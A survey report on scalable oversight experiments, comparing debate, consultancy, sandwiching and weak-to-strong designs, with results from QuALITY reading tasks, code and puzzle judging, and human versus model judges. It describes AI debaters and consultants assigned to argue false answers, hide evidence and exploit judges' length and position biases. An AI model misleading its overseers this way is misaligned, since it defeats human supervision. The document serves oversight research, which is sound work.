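# Differences in experimental design across debate, sandwiching and weak-to-strong studies of scalable oversight

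## What do scalable oversight experiments test, and what must each one decide?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they are more capable than the supervisor. The term's emphasis has shifted a little, from the supervisor's limited time to the supervisor's limited ability. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) instead described it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires.

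In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra uses health advice to illustrate the difficulty. Someone with a persistent cough asks a chatbot what to do. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor could read, along with plenty of debunked research and amateur opinion. It may well be able to give excellent advice, but it may not do so, and the person cannot tell. Now suppose the model's training is supervised by people who are no better at judging the advice. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. If the raters cannot tell good advice from advice that only sounds good, training will reward both.

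A doctor can still check an answer about a cough, but the harder cases are those that no expert can check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code and a human who must decide whether the code is safe to run.

Those cases are hard to experiment on directly, because a researcher who cannot check a system's answers cannot tell whether the supervision worked. So researchers build a small version of the problem, with a question whose answer they already know, a judge who cannot find that answer alone, and an expert who can. The judge hears from the expert, who may be misleading, and commits to an answer. The researchers then compare that answer with the correct one.

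### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue with each other. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can. After training, a user can take the agent's opening answer without running a debate.

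Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is right, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, since an equally able opponent can expose a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport, but Alice had an incentive to mention it. The debaters also did not have to list all the merits of both places, because the debate followed a single line of argument to a point that the judge could assess.

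Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives the bet some mathematical backing. In this model, the judge is a fast procedure H that answers yes or no. Alone, H can settle only the questions q that it can work out directly. With one expert to supply evidence x, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where the answer is yes if H(q, x) accepts some x. With an opponent who replies y, the answer is yes if there is an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent gives, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange extends this alternating chain of ∃ and ∀. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it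 takes.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over one number. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction, then check whether that number is prime.

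All this assumes perfect players, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. They also list ways real judges could fail. A judge who already believes the false answer may keep believing it whatever the other side argues. A dispute over a long proof in unfamiliar mathematics may come down to a step that the judge still cannot follow. Whether debate helps a judge reach the true answer is therefore an empirical question that depends on the judge and the task.

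Irving and colleagues had no debaters who could reason better than the judge, so in their first experiment they gave the debaters more information instead. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. Each program named a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all. The judge chose between the two digits from those pixels alone. The researchers decided beforehand which program would be honest and which would lie.

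### Other designs, and the word "protocol"

Cotra's post proposed a different kind of test, sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, and ask the non-experts to get reliable work out of the model. The experts only check the result at the end.

Weak-to-strong studies, which Burns and colleagues introduced, replace the human supervisor with a small model. A larger model trains on the small model's labels, including the incorrect ones. The researchers then measure how much the larger model outperforms the small one.

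These categories overlap. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes its experiment, in which people debate before human judges, as a variant of sandwiching.

The vocabulary overlaps too, and this is more confusing because "protocol" has two meanings. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses "scalable oversight protocol" for a procedure, such as debate, that produces a training signal for a highly capable AI from a weaker judge's supervision. But a protocol can also be the plan of a study: who takes part, what they see and what the researchers measure. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses the word both ways, for debate itself and for its "human experiment protocol". Readers could therefore assume that two studies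 of debate share a design, when the experiments can have little else in common. From here on, this report calls debate an oversight method and uses "protocol" only for the design of an experiment.

### QuALITY and a sample question

Several of these teams used the same dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which contains multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Hired writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote ten questions with four options each.

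Two sets of readers then tried the questions. Five people per question had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to pick an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 questions that had a majority answer and that most of the untimed readers found clear. The HARD subset is the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong, which suggests that skimming is not enough to answer them. The answer key is good but imperfect. When new readers read a sample of the texts in full, their majority answer matched the key on about 89% of HARD questions.

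A forgotten science-fiction story works well as the text hidden from a judge, who can hardly guess the plot from general knowledge. It is also long enough to give both sides plenty to quote. The untimed readers marked the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor", which gives a dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend. Khan and colleagues add a practical reason for using stories, which is that models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a false answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and this makes the judge's job trivial.

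*L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of long-text tests, reprints one of the science-fiction questions: why did Syme accept the mission with Tate? The correct answer is that he expected to pick up a reward along the way. The other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life and jumped at an adventure.

### What researchers must choose

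To turn Syme's question into an experiment, a team must choose a task, a judge, a baseline and a measure of success. It must also decide what creates the gap between judge and expert, who picks the side to be argued, and whether to train anything.

Teams that choose QuALITY must still make decisions about the **task**. Debate experiments usually cut the four options to two, such as the reward and respect for Tate. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept the best distractor as the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues, who converted many multiple-choice datasets, generally picked a wrong answer at random, which will often be easier to dismiss. Teams also filter questions differently. Michael and colleagues kept only HARD questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Tasks beyond QuALITY vary widely. Kenton and colleagues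 included mathematics, logic and questions about images, while Burns and colleagues used language benchmarks, chess puzzles and data on which chatbot answers people prefer. Later experiments vary too. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged debates over detective stories with known culprits, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries.

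The **judge** can be a person or a model. Michael and colleagues used only people, mostly members of a university debate team. Kenton and colleagues used models as substitutes for people, and Khan and colleagues used both. Models are cheap and keep no memory of earlier cases. A person who has judged one question about a story knows too much to judge another about the same story, which left Khan and colleagues with only 200 usable questions for their human experiments. Models have their own biases, including towards long arguments and towards whichever side appears in a particular position. Khan and colleagues therefore capped the length of the arguments and had model judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped. A team must also decide how many judges to use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests ways of combining several judges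 on one question.

An experiment must keep the judge from simply looking up why Syme went, and how it does so, the **source of the gap**, may be the most contested choice of all. The usual approach creates an information gap by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters can read the story and quote from it, and software confirms that each quotation is genuine. Bowman and colleagues instead limited time, giving people five minutes with a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A team could also create a capability gap by showing everyone the full story and using a weaker model as the judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) created a gap in tools by giving a calculator to the expert but not to the judge.

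Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap should ideally come from differences in capability, because a superhuman system's advantage over people will probably extend to reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. Khan and colleagues defend hiding the text because a judge who lacks the story has to rely on the debaters, whereas one who can see everything may ignore them and answer from its own knowledge. Hiding the text also lets researchers use their best model as the judge. Both positions have merit. Hiding the story makes for a cleaner test of whether arguments inform a judge, but it represents the original problem less faithfully.

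Researchers must also decide **who picks the side** each debater argues. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments assign the answers instead, so that one debater must argue for the reward and the other for respect. Irving and colleagues recommended this for human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth and leave nothing to test. The same choice arises in consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. In assigned consultancy, the expert argues for an answer it is given, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the expert argues for whichever answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues also ran an open form of debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given if asked directly.

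A judge's score means little without a **baseline**. The simplest is the score of an unaided judge, who sees only Syme's question and the two options and has to guess. The score of a judge who has read the story can serve as a ceiling. Michael and colleagues compared debate with assigned consultancy, which they intended as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one persuasive expert and nobody to contradict it. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would have as much text to read per round as in a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate both with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the problem and a proposed answer.

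The obvious **measure** is accuracy, or how often the judge picks the reward. Michael and colleagues also asked judges for probabilities and scored them by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who puts 80% on the reward after continuing twice scores about −0.42, while one who puts 50% on it without continuing scores −1. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead measure the expert's incentive to argue for the truth. Their agent score difference compares a run in which the expert argues for the truth with one in which it argues for the falsehood. If the judge gives the reward a probability of 0.8 in the first run and respect for Tate a probability of 0.6 in the second, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29, so the expert does slightly better by arguing for the truth. Weak-to-strong studies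 report what share of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong ceiling the student closes. Liu and colleagues measured how far rhetorical tricks moved judges towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Finally, a team must decide whether to **train** anything. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and weak-to-strong studies involve training by definition. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models to debate, and treated the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training. The proxy is loose because the theory concerns debaters that have trained against the judge until they stop improving. A model merely told to argue that Syme respected Tate hasn't had that practice. Real deployments can't yet provide better evidence; *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented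 case of a frontier lab using these oversight methods in production.

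## What have debates about a hidden text shown, with human and with model judges?

The first experiments with QuALITY found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to the dataset's questions. Each argument could be up to 500 characters, and the writer attached one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time they convinced a judge, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

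The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Quotations helped, but adding arguments did not. Judges were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with both, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

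The original arguments may have failed to help because the writers worked separately, so neither side could expose the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by paying ten writers to rebut those arguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals added, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The figures became 66.7% without arguments and rebuttals and 64.7% with them, which was still no clear difference.

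Both experiments compared debate with a strong baseline. Judges could briefly search the story, and even when they saw no arguments, they had quotations that a writer for each side had picked. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence. Later studies hid the story completely and compared debate with weaker baselines.

### Debates between people

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge could then ask questions or end the session.

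Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The team estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the two conditions were not fully comparable. The team began collecting debates in February and introduced consultancy in June, so the mix of participants changed. However, the later start would have favoured consultancy if judges improved with practice, since they learned the correct answer after every session.

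In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled consultants to make judging harder, because they would hide evidence better, and more skilled debaters to make it easier, because the honest debater would find the evidence. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

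When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much quoted text as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates it had already used. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from debate of several percentage points.

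The judges' scores look worse than their accuracy because the scores include penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes. A judge who is right three times out of four can still score below an immediate coin toss, which averages −1. Human debate averaged −0.89 and human consultancy −1.24. The two GPT-4 conditions did little better than human consultancy.

### Debates between models

Months later, Khan and colleagues got much better results from model debaters. Their debates had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. In a procedure called best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

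The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. On 47 test questions, these judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with assigned consultancy. Unaided human judges scored 60%, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over them is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same questions. Model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided.

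Best-of-16 sampling cannot be the whole reason that Khan and colleagues succeeded where Michael and colleagues had not. In an early trial, Khan's team used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael's, without selecting among arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The prompts may have mattered, as Michael and colleagues suspected theirs did. The fixed number of rounds may also have mattered, because it prevented judges from stopping too early. The scores show what models could do in 2023, and all of these debaters are now several generations old.

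The newer results conflict less with the null results of 2022 than the papers' titles suggest. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which model judges saw only arguments, only quotations, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, because free text made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead them. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human judges, who did better with quotations but got no further help from arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan's team, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

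Back-and-forth argument seems to matter less than one would expect from the theory. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Much of the benefit of debate on this task may come from each debater picking out the relevant passages.

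### Does persuasion favour the truth?

Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters help the judge or mislead them. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess. It starts from a debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with it. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair of debaters argues the questions from both sides and the researchers average the results. They then find ratings E₁ and E₂ such that the first debater's win rate is as close as possible to

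1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Two debaters with equal Elo ratings should each win half the time. The best-of-16 debater had a rating of 141, on a scale where ordinary Claude 2.1 is zero, so it should beat Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates. Researchers can calculate these ratings without knowing the right answers, which would make Elo useful for questions that people cannot answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses the same win rate and a hidden QuALITY text.

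To connect persuasion with truth, the team gave each debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the gap between these ratings determines how often the judge should be right. A gap of 200 points implies about 76% accuracy.

The team compared 20 debaters, made from four language models using different methods of selecting or revising arguments. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. When each debater faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

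This is encouraging for debate, but the correlation has other possible explanations. The underlying language model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, and the stronger models also quoted the story more accurately, so they may have helped the judge because they were better readers. The correlation was also weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments. In another experiment with hidden QuALITY texts, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported no strong relationship between debaters' Elo ratings and judge accuracy.

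Ratings also depend on who is judging. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by two weaker debaters, which model judges had rated at 79 and −60. People were less accurate with both than with the best-of-16 debater, as the theory predicts. But their results for the two were nearly identical despite the 139-point gap in ratings, so people and models are evidently not persuaded by quite the same things.

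### The same dataset can be easy or hard

Model judges reached similar accuracy with debate in two studies, but the gain over their unaided accuracy differed widely. Khan and colleagues' judge scored 48% unaided, which is no better than guessing, and 76% with debate, a gain of 28 points. Radhakrishnan's judge scored about 67% without seeing any arguments. With debate it scored 73% at first and 78% after training, a gain of between 6 and 11 points.

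The choice of questions is a likely cause. Khan and colleagues used only HARD questions about science fiction that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and found clear. Radhakrishnan tested the judge on 500 questions chosen at random and trained on the other 1,586. The total of 2,086 matches the size of QuALITY's development set, one of the dataset's three parts, which suggests the questions came from there. According to Pang and colleagues, only 51% of that set belongs to the HARD subset, and about a quarter of it concerns magazine articles and other nonfiction. A model might guess some answers to the nonfiction questions from general knowledge.

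Other results confirm that selection affects scores. When Pang and colleagues gave models the questions and four options without the text, the best model scored 43.3% on the full test set and 38.2% on its HARD questions. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, people with only the story scored 70% when the wrong option was one that had fooled hurried readers, and 63% when it was one that careful readers had called the best distractor. Arnesen and colleagues classed questions as easy or hard, and judges of debates scored 82.5% on the easy ones and 65.7% on the hard ones.

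None of this proves that selection produced the gap between 48% and 67%. The judges were different models, and Radhakrishnan told the judge in its instructions that most hurried readers had failed each question, which would not be true of the full development set. The 48% figure also comes from only 47 questions, so its standard error is about seven points. Testing one unaided judge on both sets of questions would show whether selection caused the gap.

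Apart from their source of questions, these studies have little in common:

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge's access to the text | Length of debate | Questions | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Human writers | 194 online workers | Full text for 90 seconds | One argument each | Those with a tempting wrong option | 68–72% | 72–74% with text and quotations |
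| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Human writers | 16 selected freelancers | Full text within a 5-minute limit | Argument and rebuttal | From the one-turn study | 72% | 75% with text and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly student debaters | The same people | Quotations only | Judge decides, and pays for length | HARD fiction, needing wider context | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
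| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 21 people; models | Quotations only | Three rounds, 900 words | HARD fiction, strictly filtered | 88% people; 76% models | Consultancy: 78% people, 54% models. Unaided: 60% people, 48% models |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, with training | Claude 2, with training | Quotations only | One argument each, written separately | 500 at random | 73–78% | 66–67% unaided |

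Accuracy with debate ranges from 68% to 88%, but ranking the studies by these figures would make little sense because the judges had different access to the story. For example, a score of 72% from a judge who skimmed the story isn't comparable to 76% from one who never saw it.

### Can model judges stand in for people?

Model judges don't need to be as accurate as people to be useful in experiments, as long as their results show which oversight methods help people and by roughly how much.

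In the study by Khan and colleagues, models passed the first part of that test. Both kinds of judge were most accurate with debate, followed by consultancy, then no help. But consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the models' by only 6. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 22 points with models and 10 with people, so a researcher who tested only models would have overestimated that lead for people.

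Some of the difference may come from bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo often changed its verdict when the two answers swapped positions. GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people who had a debate to read, but in a quarter of the cases where it did change its verdict, it was more than 98% confident both times. Model judges also gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words per argument than to those who wrote 100.

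Newer models still have these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared model judges of different sizes and versions on four datasets. The stronger judges still showed some bias towards position and length, though less than the weaker ones. Replacing a judge with a newer release did not reliably improve it, so two studies that use different versions of a model as judges may get different results from the same debates.

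Human judges have similar weaknesses. In the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words in an argument made a judge about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Liu and colleagues recently found that manipulative styles of argument, including padding, moved human verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

People and models may be equally accurate but right about different questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, using sources the researchers supplied. Unlike readers of an obscure science-fiction story, these judges already had opinions on the subject.

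Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy was 60.0%, slightly below its starting level. Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, where it could have been due to chance.

GPT-4o also judged the debates, and its accuracy of 69.8% was almost the same as the human judges'. But it gave the same verdict as the human judge only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so the model's errors resembled people's only slightly. Rahman and colleagues then told the model to adopt the background and beliefs of a particular participant. This raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same, at 66.1%.

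*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the newest comparison (October 2026), finds a sharper contrast between human and model judges. It reports experiments with 507 people and eight model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before non-experts, with no hidden text. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Among model judges given no special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

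The results for human and model judges did differ, but the two groups started from very different levels of accuracy. The researchers had arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false belief about the topic, so the people's initial accuracy was below 50%. Even after a debate, they were only a little better than chance. The strongest models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers they could be talked out of.

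To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs. This lowered initial accuracy to roughly 50%, and two of the five leading models then improved significantly after debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, and when it was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate. It may have been following that instruction. A person with a mistaken belief hasn't been told to keep it, so a model instructed this way is a doubtful substitute for a human judge.

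Combining verdicts appears to help human judges more than model judges. Khan and colleagues found that pooling several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to at least 95%. A majority vote over repeated judgments by GPT-4-Turbo added only about four points. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because part of the human gain may have come from averaging over weak debates as well as careless judges. In the 2026 experiments, a weighted vote of people was 65.3% accurate, compared with 61.3% for individuals, while enlarging a panel of models from three to seven made no significant difference. A plausible reason, offered by Yang and colleagues, is that asking a model again adds little when its errors are correlated. Ten verdicts from one model may therefore be much less informative than ten from different people.

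## Does debate still help when the judge can see everything the debaters see?

Debate has done best so far with judges who could not read the story. Such judges are easy to help because a short quotation, such as one about the reward Syme expects, can settle the question without difficult reasoning.

If the debaters disagree about whether a program has a bug and the judge can see the whole program, quoting a line gives the judge no new information. A debater has to point to the step that goes wrong and explain why, and the judge has to follow the explanation and check it. So experiments with an information gap mostly test whether debate passes on evidence, while experiments with a capability gap test whether debate helps a weaker judge check a stronger reasoner's work.

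Debate also has less room to help a judge who can see everything, because that judge may already be right 80% of the time without it. An unaided judge who can't see the story often does little better than guessing.

The two gaps overlap, because being more capable includes knowing more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* hid nothing from the judges, and debate still improved people's accuracy. But the debates concerned obscure discoveries, so the debaters could supply facts that the judges lacked, much as a quotation does. The researchers also asked a separate group about a related claim that their debate had not covered. This group was right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question they had seen debated. They may have learned something general about the topic, but the result was also compatible with guessing.

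### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first wide comparison of the two gaps in 2024, with nine tasks, 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. These texts were stories from QuALITY, shorter passages from the BoolQ dataset, and explanations of the answers to GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In five other tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These covered mathematics, logic, academic knowledge, truthfulness, and GPQA without the explanations. The ninth task used questions about images, which the judge could also see.

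Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, who argued for assigned answers over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were roughly equal.

On the hidden-article tasks, debate beat both assigned consultancy and the unaided judge, except that Gemma 7B did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it read the article itself. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat assigned consultancy, but its advantage over the unaided judge mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference on those either.

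Kenton and colleagues put most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. This is reasonable, but it leaves the case for debate resting on one judge out of four, whose result would not be statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. These tasks together contained 640 questions, so a gain as large as the one Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY would have been easy to detect.

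Later evidence supports the suspicion about very weak judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three small open models all became less accurate after debate when they had no instructions about what to believe. Only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant.

Kenton and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy also barely changed when debaters submitted their first attempt at each argument instead of the most persuasive of four, or when the judge saw six worked examples. Letting the second debater read the first one's latest argument before replying made no difference either. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) either had no effect on accuracy or lowered it. They suspect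 that a weak judge relies less on the debaters' better reasoning when it does its own.

Two of these null results are mildly bad news for debate. Adding rounds didn't measurably improve judges' accuracy, although in theory later rounds are where an honest debater exposes a lie. Nor did picking the most persuasive of several arguments. This is an easy substitute for training a debater to win, so we might have hoped it would help.

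Stronger debaters also helped less than they had on QuALITY. The team calculated Elo ratings for five debaters: four models and a version of the strongest that picked the best of four arguments. On the hidden-article tasks, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less between debaters. Every debater was more persuasive when defending the truth, but this advantage did not clearly grow with rating. As Khan and colleagues had warned, a judge who can see everything may ignore the debaters.

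The choice of models probably biased these results in both directions. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so the judges may have been unusually bad at using a debate. But the debaters' honesty training may have made the judge's job too easy, a problem that Khan and colleagues had used stories to avoid. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024), David Rein describes two pilots for a study of a capability gap, in which human judges with no programming experience had to say which of two outputs a function would produce. The team ran into the same problem and dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

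### Code and puzzles

Newer models have produced larger gains when nothing is hidden from the judge, though not consistently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal published in May 2026, uses a different form of debate. The same model plays both proposer and critic. The proposer writes a solution to a problem and argues for it, and the critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic.

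The team used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives examples of an unstated rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a judge who accepts everything scores well whenever most solutions are correct. The team therefore used macro-F1. This starts with a separate F1 score for each class, correct solutions and incorrect ones:

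F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, FP is the number it wrongly puts there, and FN is the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted equally regardless of its size.

For example, suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. Another judge accepts 63 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 78% and its macro-F1 is 0.71. The second judge leads by 8 points in accuracy and 30 in macro-F1, so gains in macro-F1 are not directly comparable with the gains in accuracy from other debate studies.

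Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three pairings of debater and judge, and did nothing detectable for the other two:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
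| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges did not reject noticeably more right ones. If the verdicts are used as rewards, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a model for flawed work teaches it to produce more.

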